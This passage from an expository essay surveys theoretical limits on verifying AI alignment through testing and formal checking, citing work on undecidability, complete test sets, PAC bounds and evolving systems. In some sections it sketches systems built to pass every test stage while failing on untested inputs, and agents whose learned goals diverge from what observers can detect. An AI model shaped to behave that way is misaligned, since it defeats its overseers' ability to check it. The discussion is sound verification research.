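- Methods that calculate guaranteed limits on a network's outputs are sound and fast, but they often reach no conclusion.
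- Answering "aligned" every time is complete and fast, but not sound.

The theorem about testing is stated as a limit on completeness and the theorem about computation as a limit on tractability, but both say that no verifier is sound, complete and tractable, so either would give the trilemma by itself. They differ in which verifiers they cover. The proof about testing assumes that systems with identical answers receive identical verdicts, which holds only for black-box verifiers. It doesn't cover a verifier that can read a threshold classifier's program, find θ there and compare it with 0.05.

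### Missing information and hard computation

A black-box tester who cannot tell *f* from *g* lacks information that no amount of computing power can supply. Someone with the complete code has all the information, since the code determines every answer, but may still find it too hard to work out what the code will do.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and "opens the safe", a forbidden action, if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is therefore safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps without a violation. Although anyone can read the whole program, nobody could certify it as safe when the paper appeared in November 2026, because the conjecture was still an open problem.

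No general method can handle all such programs, because the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose an algorithm could determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops. Then we could write a program G that reads another program's code and uses the algorithm to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. If the prediction is "stops", G runs forever, and otherwise it stops. Given its own code, G stops exactly when the algorithm predicts that it won't, so no such algorithm exists.

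*Rice's theorem* extends this to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs in a general-purpose programming language. The proof is short:

1. Let *z* be a program that runs for ever without any output. Assume that *z* lacks the property. (If it has the property, apply the argument to the opposite property.)
2. Choose a program *q* that has the property.
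3. For any program M and input *w*, build a new program that first runs M on *w* without showing any output, and then behaves like *q*.
4. If M stops, the new program behaves like *q* and has the property. If M never stops, it behaves like *z* and lacks the property.
5. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

A feedforward neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and cannot run for ever, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it, but checking it can still be hard. In a ReLU network, each unit calculates a weighted sum and outputs the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. Once we know which units output 0, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check, but *k* units have up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns. Agarwal cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking simple linear requirements on such networks is *NP-complete*,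 so no method is fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Even P = NP would not help a black-box tester, who would still see identical answers from *f* and *g*. The Goldbach program is hard to judge even with full access to its code.

### Why a particular system may still have a proof

Rice's theorem and NP-completeness concern methods that must work for every system in a class. They don't rule out a proof about a particular system. For instance, a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would also prove that a program searching for a counterexample will never find one.

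Agarwal's own experiment shows that a method can fail at a task that is still possible. A network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units was trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast method that calculates bounds on the output certified this for up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive for larger parts. Agarwal presents this as confirming the trilemma, but the method reads the network's weights, so a lack of tests cannot explain its failure. The units correspond to 32 lines in the input plane, which divide it into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so an ordinary computer can check the corners of every piece and find either a proof or a counterexample.

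Pérez-Acle gives an example of a safe program that a sound set of rules cannot certify. Call a set of rules for certifying programs as safe a *rulebook* if a computer can check each certificate in finite time, and call it sound if it never certifies an unsafe program. For any sound rulebook, consider a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. Since a sound rulebook never does this, no certificate exists, the search never succeeds, and the program is safe. Anyone who accepts that the rulebook is sound can follow this proof, even though the rulebook itself cannot certify the program.

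Such programs are designed to defeat their checkers. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% of them were unsafe. Watching for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but watching for 128 steps missed none at any program length tested. These figures exclude programs whose behaviour remained unresolved. The percentages do not apply to trained systems, because random instructions are a poor model of them. But the results do show that checking can be impossible in the worst case and still easy in typical cases.

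A verifier can also be useful even if it is incomplete. Pérez-Acle cites the checker for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel. The checker accepts only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. Developers can then rewrite rejected programs in a form the checker accepts.

These limits on verification do not show that alignment is impossible. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents five lines of mathematical argument and calls each sufficient to demonstrate "the impossibility of alignment". But the one-changed-input argument starts with a correct system and shows only that a fixed test set cannot certify it. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) concludes more narrowly that the computational results count against a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use, but do not make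 every restricted system or requirement hard to verify.

### What changes for deployed language models

A deployed language model accepts a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and calculates with fixed-precision numbers. Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to such a model and relies on NP-hardness instead.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether a given text-classifying transformer accepts any text at all. If accepting a text counts as a failure, this is the same as asking whether the system ever fails. For some kinds of idealised transformer, no algorithm can always answer this question when texts can be any length. Limiting the length makes it decidable, because a program can try every text up to the limit.

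Fixed precision can also make an exhaustive search possible. Sälzer and colleagues show that if a transformer in one such class accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the network. A program looking for an accepted text therefore needs to search only up to that length. The search may still take far too long in practice. For a broader class of fixed-precision transformers, they prove that every general method takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. Methods that sometimes answer "don't know" can be faster.

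In other designs, a failure can appear only on much longer texts. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) construct a series of transformers, numbered by *n*, in which each attention head looks at just one position at a time. The transformers' size grows only polynomially with *n*, but the shortest text each one accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. This is more than four billion symbols for *n* = 5 and more than 18 billion billion for *n* = 6. If acceptance marks a failure, a tester could try every shorter text and find nothing wrong. A context window rules out such failures, since the model never receives a text long enough to trigger them.

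Even the texts that fit are too numerous to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 pieces. A fixed test set covers almost none of them, and the one-changed-input argument applies to any text it leaves out. Reading the weights could in principle supply the missing information, but Bergsträßer and colleagues write that transformers are still largely out of reach for formal verification, despite considerable progress with feedforward networks.

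Memory and tools can bring undecidability back. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single finite-precision transformer cannot do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length. They also prove that an agent combining such transformers with unlimited memory and simple tools can carry out any computation that a computer program can. Rice's theorem therefore applies to such agents.

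Real agents have limited storage, so the question becomes decidable again in theory. If a program with *m* bits of memory, including its current position in the code, receives no new input and runs for 2ᵐ steps without opening the safe, it has repeated a state and will never open it. With 100 bits of memory, 2ᵐ is about 10³⁰ steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every such program cannot be much faster in the worst case. The program that defeats faster checkers runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

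## Assumptions under which a finite test set settles the question

The one-changed-input argument fails if the tester can rule out the faulty copy *g* in advance. The *hypothesis class* is the set of systems the tester considers possible before testing. A test set is *complete* for a class if any two systems in the class that behave differently also differ on at least one test. (A complete test set is different from a complete verifier.) Some infinite classes have very small complete test sets.

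### Polynomials, short programs and small networks

Suppose a tester knows that a black box computes a polynomial of degree at most 2, and the inputs 0, 1 and 2 give 1, 3 and 7. The box must then compute *x*² + *x* + 1, so it will output 1,001,001 for the input 1,000. In general, any *d* + 1 different inputs are a complete test set for polynomials of degree at most *d*. If two such polynomials agree at *d* + 1 points, their difference has at least *d* + 1 zeros. A polynomial of degree at most *d* has at most *d* zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so the two polynomials are identical.

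If the degree could be 3, the box might compute *x*² + *x* + 1 + *c*·*x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) for any number *c*. All of these polynomials give 1, 3 and 7, but at input 3 they give 13 + 6*c*. The three tests provide no evidence that the degree is at most 2, because any three results fit some polynomial of degree at most 2. A fourth test could refute the assumption but not prove it.

*Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes* (Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux, 2000) extends this idea to recursive programs. One of its classes contains functions that start at some value and then either grow by a fixed amount at each step or change once and stay constant. The inputs 0, 1 and 2 are a complete test set for this class. Inputs 0 and 1 are not enough, because they don't distinguish the sequences 0, 1, 2, 3, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, …, which both belong to the class. With a larger class of this kind,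 the same method shows that testing four lists, of lengths 0 to 3, settles whether a certain list-reversing program always preserves length. The method is not pure black-box testing, since it analyses the program's text to determine the program's class.

Nobody knows how to place a large neural network in such a small class. Developers do know its architecture, but even tiny architectures may have no finite complete test set. With relu(*z*) standing for a ReLU unit's output when its weighted sum is *z*, a network with one input and three such units can compute

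20 · ( relu(*x* − 0.4) − 2 relu(*x* − 0.45) + relu(*x* − 0.5) ).

The network's output is 0 up to *x* = 0.4, rises to 1 at 0.45, and is 0 again from 0.5 onwards. A tester who tries *x* = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 cannot distinguish it from a network that always outputs 0. However many inputs the tester adds, a narrower spike will fit between two of them.

### Finite classes and adequate test sets

Computers store weights with limited precision, so a given architecture allows only finitely many networks. Every finite class has a finite complete test set, because the tester can include one distinguishing input for each pair of systems that behave differently. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (Martin, 1976) proves this for programs and shows that the expected number of test points is at most the logarithm of the number of programs.

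The number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate programs when each test eliminates a fixed share of those remaining. If each test halves them, ten tests reduce 1,024 programs to one. But Martin's bound concerns an average, and some classes need far more tests. If 1,000 faulty programs each fail on a single, different input, as the circuits with one extra gate do, certifying the correct program takes 1,000 tests.

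In 1982, Budd and Angluin distinguished two properties of test sets, which Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, define as follows:

- A test set is *reliable* for a program P if P can pass it only by being correct on every input.
- A test set is *adequate* for P, relative to a set of alternative programs, if every alternative that behaves differently from P gives a different output on at least one test.

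Reliability is little help in choosing tests, because a tester would need to know whether P is correct to tell whether a test set is reliable. If P is correct, even the empty test set is reliable, and if P is faulty, any test set containing an input that exposes a fault is reliable. Adequacy, by contrast, depends only on P and the alternatives. If the alternatives include a correct program, passing an adequate test set proves P correct.

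Bergadano and Gunetti generate adequate test sets with a loop, an approach now known as *learning-based testing*:

1. Find an alternative that agrees with P on all the tests so far.
2. Look for an input on which it differs from P, and add that input to the tests. If the two are equivalent, cross the alternative off.
3. Repeat until no alternatives are left.

Suppose program P accepts orders of three or more items, and the alternatives are programs with any other minimum from 0 to 8. A minimum of 0 differs from P on an order of 0 items, so that order becomes the first test. A minimum of 8 agrees with P on that test but differs on an order of 3, which becomes the second. A minimum of 1 agrees with P on both tests but differs on an order of 2, which becomes the third. Every alternative now differs from P on at least one test. A person then checks whether the program should refuse orders of 0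 and 2 and accept orders of 3. If so, and if the correct rule is a minimum from 0 to 8, P is correct.

In Bergadano and Gunetti's system, the programmer defines the alternatives by listing lines that a correct program might contain, so four optional lines give 16 alternatives. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) made a similar assumption in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, where they defined good test data as data that proves a program correct if the program is "not pathological". These assumptions are plausible for ordinary software because programmers tend to make certain kinds of mistakes. A neural network's faults do not come from mistyped lines, so there is no comparable list of likely alternatives.

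*A Recursion Theoretic Approach to Program Testing* (Cherniavsky and Smith, 1987) compares testing with inductive inference, the task of working out a program from examples of its behaviour. In both tasks, a finite sample must distinguish one program from all the others. But inference becomes easier if the learner may keep changing its guess. Suppose the class contains a program that always outputs 0 and, for each whole number, a program that outputs 1 for that number and 0 for every other. A learner can identify any of these programs in the limit, just as a tester can decide in the limit whether the assistant ever fails, but no finite test set is adequate for the program that always outputs 0.

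### Machines with a known number of states

A *finite-state machine* has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and the next input determine its output and its next state. The vending machine and Moore's lamp are both examples. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) traces the link between testing and machine learning back to Moore's 1956 paper on experiments with such machines.

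If the number of states has no known limit, no finite set of input sequences is complete, since the machine might count its inputs and misbehave only after the longest test. A known limit is enough to rule this out. Suppose the specification is a machine with *n* states, the machine under test has at most *m*, and the tester can reset it. The following proof treats the two machines as one collection of at most N = *n* + *m* states:

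1. Put two states in the same group if they give the same outputs for every input sequence of length *k*. For *k* = 0, all states are in one group.
2. Increase *k* by one at a time. Groups can split but never merge. Two states separate at the next step only if some input leads them to states that separated at the current step, so if no group splits at one step, none will split later.
3. Every step before that adds at least one group, and there are at most N groups, so the splitting is over by *k* = N − 1.
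4. If the two starting states give the same outputs for every sequence of length N − 1, they therefore do so for every sequence of any length.

This test suite is complete but large. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, describes a much smaller one, now called the *W-method*. Chow's example is a four-state design that reads text and prints the comments enclosed between /* and */. It has three inputs: a slash, an asterisk, and any other character. If the correct machine also has at most four states, the proof above calls for all 3⁷ = 2,187 sequences of seven inputs. The W-method needs only 26 sequences of at most five inputs, which it builds from two parts:

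- The set P contains the empty sequence and, for each of the 12 transitions (four states times three inputs), a sequence that ends with that transition. This gives 13 sequences.
- The set W contains inputs whose outputs tell the states apart. In this example a slash and an asterisk are enough.

The tester follows each sequence in P with each sequence in W. The sequences in W are necessary because a machine can give the right output and still move to the wrong state. Tests that only use every transition once can miss such errors. Trying every path through a program can also miss errors, as Martin showed in *Program Testing and Conditional Correctness* (1976).

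If the correct machine may have more states than the design, the tester must also insert every sequence of up to *m* − *n* inputs between the two parts, because the extra states might matter only after such a sequence. Allowing ten more states in Chow's example multiplies the 26 sequences by 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573, which gives about 2.3 million. Chow leaves the choice of *m* to human judgement.

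Many testers have no specification in the form of a machine. Rahman and Eisty report that most learning-based methods therefore infer one from the system's responses. One such method, which Peled and colleagues introduced in 1999, alternates between inferring a machine and testing the system against it. Testers still need a limit on the number of states, because a machine inferred from finitely many responses may lack some of the system's states.

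### The combination lock

The following machine shows why no choice of test sequences could avoid this exponential growth. It takes binary inputs and fails on the *k*th input after a reset if the first *k* inputs match a secret code. In every other case it responds acceptably, so after a wrong digit it cannot fail until the next reset.

With the code 101, the lock needs four states: no digits yet, one correct digit, two correct digits, and closed. A lock with a *k*-digit code needs *k* + 1 states. A machine that never fails needs one. To certify that machine within the class of machines with at most *k* + 1 states, a tester must rule out a lock for each of the 2ᵏ codes. Each test sequence starts with only one code, so it can expose at most one lock. The tester therefore needs at least 2ᵏ sequences, which is eight for three digits, 1,048,576 for twenty and about 1.1 trillion for forty.

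A lock is easier to test if it fails whenever the *latest* *k* inputs match the code, because one long sequence can then try many codes. The ten digits 0001011100, for example, contain all eight three-digit binary codes. But a sequence that contains every code still needs at least 2ᵏ + *k* − 1 digits, because each digit after the first *k* − 1 completes only one code.

A neural network's hardware limits its number of states, but that limit is far too high for practical testing. A network that carries 1,000 16-bit numbers from one step to the next has up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ states. A tester could assume a much lower limit to get a manageable test suite. Passing that suite would not confirm the assumption, because a system that behaves correctly until it receives one particular input sequence, longer than any in the suite, would also pass.

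### Accepting a small error

If all codes are equally likely inputs, a lock with a code of twenty binary digits fails about once in a million attempts. A tester who can accept failures this rare doesn't need to find the code. The *probably approximately correct* (PAC) framework, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant developed for machine learning, gives the number of tests such a tester needs.

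Suppose the hypothesis class H contains |H| systems, and the tester draws *m* inputs independently from a fixed distribution. If

*m* ≥ (1/ε) ( ln |H| + ln(1/δ) ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every system in H that answers all *m* tests correctly has a failure rate of at most ε.

To prove this, take a system whose failure rate is above ε. It passes one random test with probability less than 1 − ε, and all *m* tests with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |H| such systems, so the probability that any of them passes all *m* tests is at most |H| e^(−ε*m*). The condition on *m* makes this at most δ.

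For the 2²⁰ locks with twenty-digit codes, an error of ε = 1% and a risk of δ = 5%, the formula gives 1,686 tests instead of more than a million. Nearly all the locks pass these tests although each has a fault, but the fault affects far fewer than 1% of codes.

The size of H matters much more than δ. There are 2^(2²⁰) ways to assign an output of 0 or 1 to every twenty-bit input. If H contains all of them, the formula gives about 73 million tests, although there are only about a million inputs. For a network with a billion weights of 16 bits each, H contains at most 2^(16 billion) networks, and the formula gives about 1.1 trillion tests. Here the tester knows that the system belongs to H, because the developer chose the architecture, but H is too large for the bound to be useful. The tester needs the term ln |H| if somebody may have picked the system because it did well on the tests. For one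 system chosen before the tests, a few hundred random tests can give a useful limit on the failure rate.

For infinite classes, similar bounds can use the *VC dimension* in place of ln |H|. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of outputs. Agarwal's threshold classifiers have a VC dimension of 1, because a single input can receive either output, but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two inputs and 0 to the larger. Rahman and Eisty describe how Romanik and Vitter used this dimension in 1996 to bound the number of test cases for a class of programs.

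Walkinshaw and colleagues note that there is no general way to determine |H| for the behaviour of ordinary software. They instead consider only which blocks of code run during a test. Each block runs in all tests, in none, or in only some, so a program with *n* blocks has 3ⁿ possible patterns. Their example program, which classifies triangles by side length, has 16 blocks. With ε and δ both at 10%, the formula gives 199 tests.

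The method was checked on 7,198 Java classes, leaving out the 4.7% for which the test generator crashed or ran out of time or memory. Doubling the number of tests beyond the bound raised code coverage by more than ten percentage points in only 22 classes.

This guarantee concerns coverage, and the tests can still miss rare cases. If the triangle's sides are random whole numbers from 1 to 100, only one triangle in 10,000 is equilateral, so 199 tests have about a 2% chance of running the line that handles equilateral triangles. Tests can also run a line without revealing a bug in it. Code coverage provides almost no information about neural networks. A typical feedforward network does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so the first test runs all its code.

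### Predicting an agent from its world model

A tester can also make assumptions about why a system behaves as it does. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an agent will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent chooses whatever leads to the best average outcome according to its *world model*, a causal model of how its actions affect things. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where people have observed the agent.

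Their example is a medical assistant that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which an observer cannot tell apart. Z is a measure of blood pressure, and an outcome of 1 means the patient is healthy.

| Patient type | Z | Outcome of treatment 0 | Outcome of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
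| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the new environment, every patient takes a second drug that sets Z to 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, so treatment 1 helps both and treatment 0 helps one of them. Nobody has observed types 2, 3 and 5 with Z at 1, so the assistant's model may predict anything for them. In the model, treatment 1 could therefore help two to five types, and treatment 0 one to four. The advantage of treatment 1 lies between −0.4 (2/5 − 4/5) and 0.8 (5/5 − 1/5). This could be positive or negative, so the observer cannot predict which treatment the assistant will choose.

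Prediction becomes possible if the new conditions were already common. Suppose 80% of all patients had Z = 1 and recovered when given treatment 1, while 60% had Z = 1 and did not recover when given treatment 0. After the change, treatment 1 would help at least 80% of patients and treatment 0 at most 40%, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. Observing the agent in several environments narrows these bounds. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no behavioural data can rule out any action if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how.

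Relaxing the assumptions widens the range in the example, which was −0.4 to 0.8. If the assistant's model may be wrong by up to 10% in total variation (a measure of the distance between probability distributions), the range becomes −0.55 to 0.88. If the assistant has learned to pursue its own measure of health, which registers "healthy" in at least 90% of cases where the patient is healthy, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If nothing is known about how its goal relates to health, the range is −1 to 1, which provides no information.

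For a large neural network, this last assumption is the hardest to justify. Bellot and colleagues cite experimental evidence that language models have something like world models, and theorems showing that an agent that succeeds in enough environments can be described by a world model. But different goals can lead to the same choices in every observed situation, so behaviour alone cannot show which goal the network has learned. The bounds also require the exact probabilities of outcomes, which a finite record can only estimate.

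### Machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building only systems that are certain to stop. If the inputs also have a fixed length of L bits, a second program can judge the output for each of the 2ᴸ inputs. Rice's theorem then no longer prevents a complete check, although Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the search may be intractable. They suggest a limit on the order of 2⁸⁰ inputs instead of 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, but 2⁸⁰ checks would still take about 38 million years at a billion per second.

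An agent that calls a network repeatedly may never stop, even if every call finishes. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend a counter that forces the agent into a final state, or a penalty that rises with time until stopping is the best option. The counter works whatever the agent's goals are, but the penalty works only if the agent actually takes it into account.

If inputs can be arbitrarily long, a finite test set may not settle the question even for a program that halts on every input. For any program M, consider a program that receives a number *n*, runs M for *n* steps, and gives an unacceptable answer if M has stopped by then and an acceptable one otherwise. This program halts on every input, and all its answers are acceptable exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that could verify every such program would therefore solve the halting problem.

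Gumbau Mezquita objects to the proposal by citing *Trakhtenbrot's theorem*, which concerns first-order logic statements about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, and one such statement is "every object has an arrow to another object". This is easy to check in one given structure, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in *every* finite structure.

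The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program M, we can write a statement that describes a run of M from start to stop. Some finite structure satisfies this statement exactly if M stops, so its negation holds in every finite structure exactly if M never stops. An algorithm that listed every statement true in all finite structures would eventually list this negation for each program that never stops. Running the programs would identify those that do stop, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

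Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked exhaustively, but argues that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee covering whatever finite configuration comes next. The theorem rules out a general method for certifying properties across all finite sizes. But if every future version must fit within a fixed, known amount of memory, there are only finitely many configurations, and checking them all is possible in principle. Gumbau Mezquita's other objection applies even to a single system, because checking one finite structure can be *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists expect some of those problems to take more than polynomial time.

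Halting is the easiest of these assumptions to establish for a large neural network. The number of operations per word is fixed, and the surrounding software can stop the output after a set number of words. Anyone who can read that software can confirm this without understanding the weights.

Melo and colleagues also describe a design that makes use of this and needs no search. A judging program checks each output before release and replaces any that it rejects with one it has approved. Every released output then satisfies the judge, whatever network is inside. The hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want, though this is easy for a simple requirement. If software cuts off a network's output at 0 and 1, we know without testing the network that the result will never exceed 1.

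## What a growing test sequence licenses that a fixed set does not

A tester who cannot place a system in a small hypothesis class can still keep adding tests. A *growing test sequence* is a sequence of finite test sets, each containing the one before, that together cover every input if the tester continues forever. For the numbered requests, the simplest is T₀ = {0}, T₁ = {0, 1}, T₂ = {0, 1, 2} and so on. The one-changed-input argument applies to each set, because each is finite, but not to the sequence as a whole.

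### A frozen system

A frozen assistant that first fails on request *k* passes stages 0 to *k* − 1 and fails stage *k*. Every faulty frozen assistant therefore fails at some stage, and a correct one passes them all. But an assistant that fails only on request 1,001 will pass a fixed test set whose highest request is 1,000, however often the tester repeats it.

For every faulty assistant there is a stage that exposes it, but no single stage exposes every faulty assistant. After a clean stage *t*, the assistant may still fail on request *t* + 1, so the tester never learns that the search is over. (This is why "never fails" is decidable only in the limit.)

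The wait can also be very long. Using 26 letters and a space, one can write about 214 trillion texts of at most ten characters. At a million tests per second, a tester would need nearly seven years to test all of these and another 176 years to test those with eleven characters. The tester can use a different order, because any order that reaches every request gives the same guarantee.

*Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) describes a working project that has no signal for when to stop testing. An AI agent repairs a network verifier, a program that works out how a computer network will behave, until it passes a collection of test scenarios. When the agent added one routing feature, the program failed 100 of 316 scenarios, and the agent repaired it until it passed them all. In every run, a test generator then read the repaired code and produced new scenarios, some of which failed. When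 the generator can produce no more, the developers still cannot tell whether any counterexamples are left.

### Stopping at a finite stage

Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, developed a theory of such series of tests. A good series has three properties:

- *Projective reliability*: a system that passes a later test also passes all the earlier ones.
- *Asymptotic validity*: a system that passes every test in the series is correct.
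- *Lack of bias*: a correct system passes every test.

The series T₀, T₁, T₂, … has all three. A fixed set repeated forever lacks the second.

The tester needs an assumption to stop at a finite stage. Bougé's *regularity hypothesis* of level *k* is that if the assistant handles requests 0 to *k* correctly, it handles all requests correctly. Under this assumption, passing stage *k* proves the assistant correct. Every assistant satisfies the hypothesis for some *k*, but the tester doesn't know how high *k* must be. If the assistant first fails on request 5,000, the hypothesis holds at every level from 5,000 upwards, and if it never fails, the hypothesis holds at every level.

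A longer clean record lets the tester rely on a weaker assumption. If the hypothesis is true at level 1,000, it is also true at level 1,001, but the reverse need not hold. For example, an assistant that fails only on request 1,001 satisfies the hypothesis at level 1,001 but not at level 1,000.

Bougé also shows that if assumptions make an infinite series of test results conclusive, they make some finite part of it conclusive too. (The theorem covers specifications with finitely many axioms.) Suppose a formal proof derives "all requests are handled correctly" from certain assumptions and the results of all the tests. A proof has finitely many lines, so it can use only finitely many results, and all of those are available by some finite stage of testing. An infinite record of passes would rule out any failure, but no proof can use the whole record.

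Bernot's *Testing Against Formal Specifications* works in the other direction, from an infinite test set to a finite one. A *testing context* combines a test set, the tester's hypotheses and an *oracle*, which is the means of judging each result. One context refines another if its hypotheses are at least as strong and, under those hypotheses, its tests reveal an error whenever the other's would. The oracle may also become more informative. As the hypotheses get stronger, the test set can shrink. In the extreme case, a tester who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests.

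Bernot's example is a program that inserts a number into a sorted list. One axiom covers the case where the new number is larger than the first item. The tester first assumes that if the axiom holds for lists with up to two items after the first, it holds for all lists. With two such items, the axiom involves four numbers, which can be ordered in 24 ways. The tester then assumes that if the axiom holds for one example of an order, it holds for every example of that order, so 24 tests are enough for lists of this length. Bernot admits that these assumptions are strong, but testers make them anyway, usually without saying so.

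### Test sets that grow but miss inputs

Making the tests larger and larger is not enough if they never reach some inputs. Bernot gives a faulty program for a stack, a pile where users can add an item (push), remove the top item (pop), or read the top item. The program counts pushes since the last pop, starting from 2 when the stack is new. If the count is 1, reading the top returns the height of the stack instead of the top item.

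Suppose a tester builds stacks of height 1, 2, 3 and so on, reads the top of each, and then pops and reads until the stack is empty. The count is at least 3 while the tester is building a stack and 0 after any pop. It is never 1, so the tester will not find the fault, however tall the stacks get. But pushing an item, popping it, pushing a 7 and reading the top returns 1 instead of 7.

The specification can also omit inputs. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1992) define an "exhaustive" test set that contains every instance of a specification's equations, but they note that it is exhaustive only for the specification. The program may accept values that the specification cannot express. Bernot remarks that more than half of the factorial programs that people have proved correct run forever when given a negative number.

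Real test suites often grow only after someone notices a failure by other means. *SEIS* (2026) describes developers who had to revise their tests while AI agents were rewriting an inference engine, the software that runs a language model. One early engine gave the same probabilities as the original on every multiple-choice question but did worse on mathematics problems that required written answers, because the multiple-choice test had never run the code that generates text piece by piece. Another version removed the marker that ends an answer, so every answer ran to the length limit. The benchmark ignored that marker, so it did not reveal the fault. Another engine worked when timed repeatedly on a single prompt but could hang on a series of different requests. The developers added tests with generated answers and varied requests. These tests covered the known gaps, but nothing guarantees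 that a suite extended in this way will eventually include every input.

### How large a complete test suite must be

*A General Testability Theory* (Rodríguez, Llana and Rabanal, 2013) classifies testing problems by the size of the test suite needed to separate every correct system from every incorrect one. Each of its five classes contains the previous one.

- **Class I**: A finite suite is enough. If a function on whole numbers either always rises or always falls, the inputs 3 and 5 show which.
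- **Class II**: Finite suites can separate any desired share, short of 100%, of the pairs of correct and incorrect systems.
- **Class III**: A complete suite exists whose tests can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A growing test sequence can work through them.
- **Class IV**: A complete suite exists, but it may be too large to number. One example is a machine that may misbehave at a single exact instant, since no numbered list contains every instant. If every fault lasts for some interval, however short, testing at all fractional times is enough, and the problem falls into Class III.
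- **Class V**: All testing problems, including those with no complete suite. A machine that should always answer *b*, but sometimes answers *c* at random, may happen to answer *b* for as long as anyone watches.

The deterministic assistant with numbered requests belongs to Class III. Whether such a problem also belongs to Class II depends on which faulty systems the tester considers possible. Rodríguez and colleagues consider all deterministic finite-state machines with two inputs and two outputs, and treat only one machine as correct. In their construction, testing all eight sequences of three inputs distinguishes the correct machine from all but about one in 16,384 faulty ones. Testing all 16 sequences of four inputs misses fewer than one in a billion. *Introducing complexity to formal testing* (Rodríguez, 2020) studies how fast test suites must grow in general as the desired certainty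 approaches 100%.

If the class is narrowed so that each faulty machine goes wrong at a single, different point, the problem is no longer in Class II. The tester has fewer machines to rule out than before, but each test rules out at most one of them. Any finite suite therefore rules out a share that shrinks towards zero as more of the class is counted.

These shares count systems, which need not be equally likely, so they are not the probability that a machine that passes is correct.

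### An evolving system that passes every stage

If the assistant evolves, stage *t* tests version *t*. Gumbau Mezquita's Proposition 1 shows that such an assistant can pass every stage although no version is correct:

1. Let version *t* answer requests 0 to *t* acceptably and all later requests unacceptably. A program can do this by comparing the request number with *t*.
2. An update rule turns version *t* into version *t* + 1 by raising that number by one.
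3. Stage *t* contains only requests 0 to *t*, so version *t* passes every test in it.
4. Version *t* fails on request *t* + 1 and on every request after that.

| | Request 0 | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | **acceptable** | failure | failure | failure | … |
| Version 1 | **acceptable** | **acceptable** | failure | failure | … |
| Version 2 | **acceptable** | **acceptable** | **acceptable** | failure | … |

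The tester sees only the bold cells, where a correct assistant would give the same results. Someone who could read the program would immediately notice the comparison with *t*. Gumbau Mezquita claims only that perfect results at every stage are logically compatible with failure at every stage, not that such a system is likely to arise by accident.

Proposition 3 concerns a fixed window, which may be any set of inputs that leaves out at least one, even an infinite set such as all even-numbered requests. Suppose the update makes the answer to some input *w* outside the window unacceptable and leaves all other answers unchanged. As in the one-changed-input argument, but with an update in place of a copy, the verifier returns the same verdict before and after. Applying the update again changes nothing, so all later versions also fail on *w*.

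### Faithful schemes and Theorem 9

Gumbau Mezquita then generalises from these two cases. A *bounded verification scheme* has a finite observation window O(*t*) for each stage and a limit on computing time, and bases its verdict only on the system's behaviour in that window. The scheme is *faithful* if it certifies the system whenever all the behaviour in the window is acceptable.

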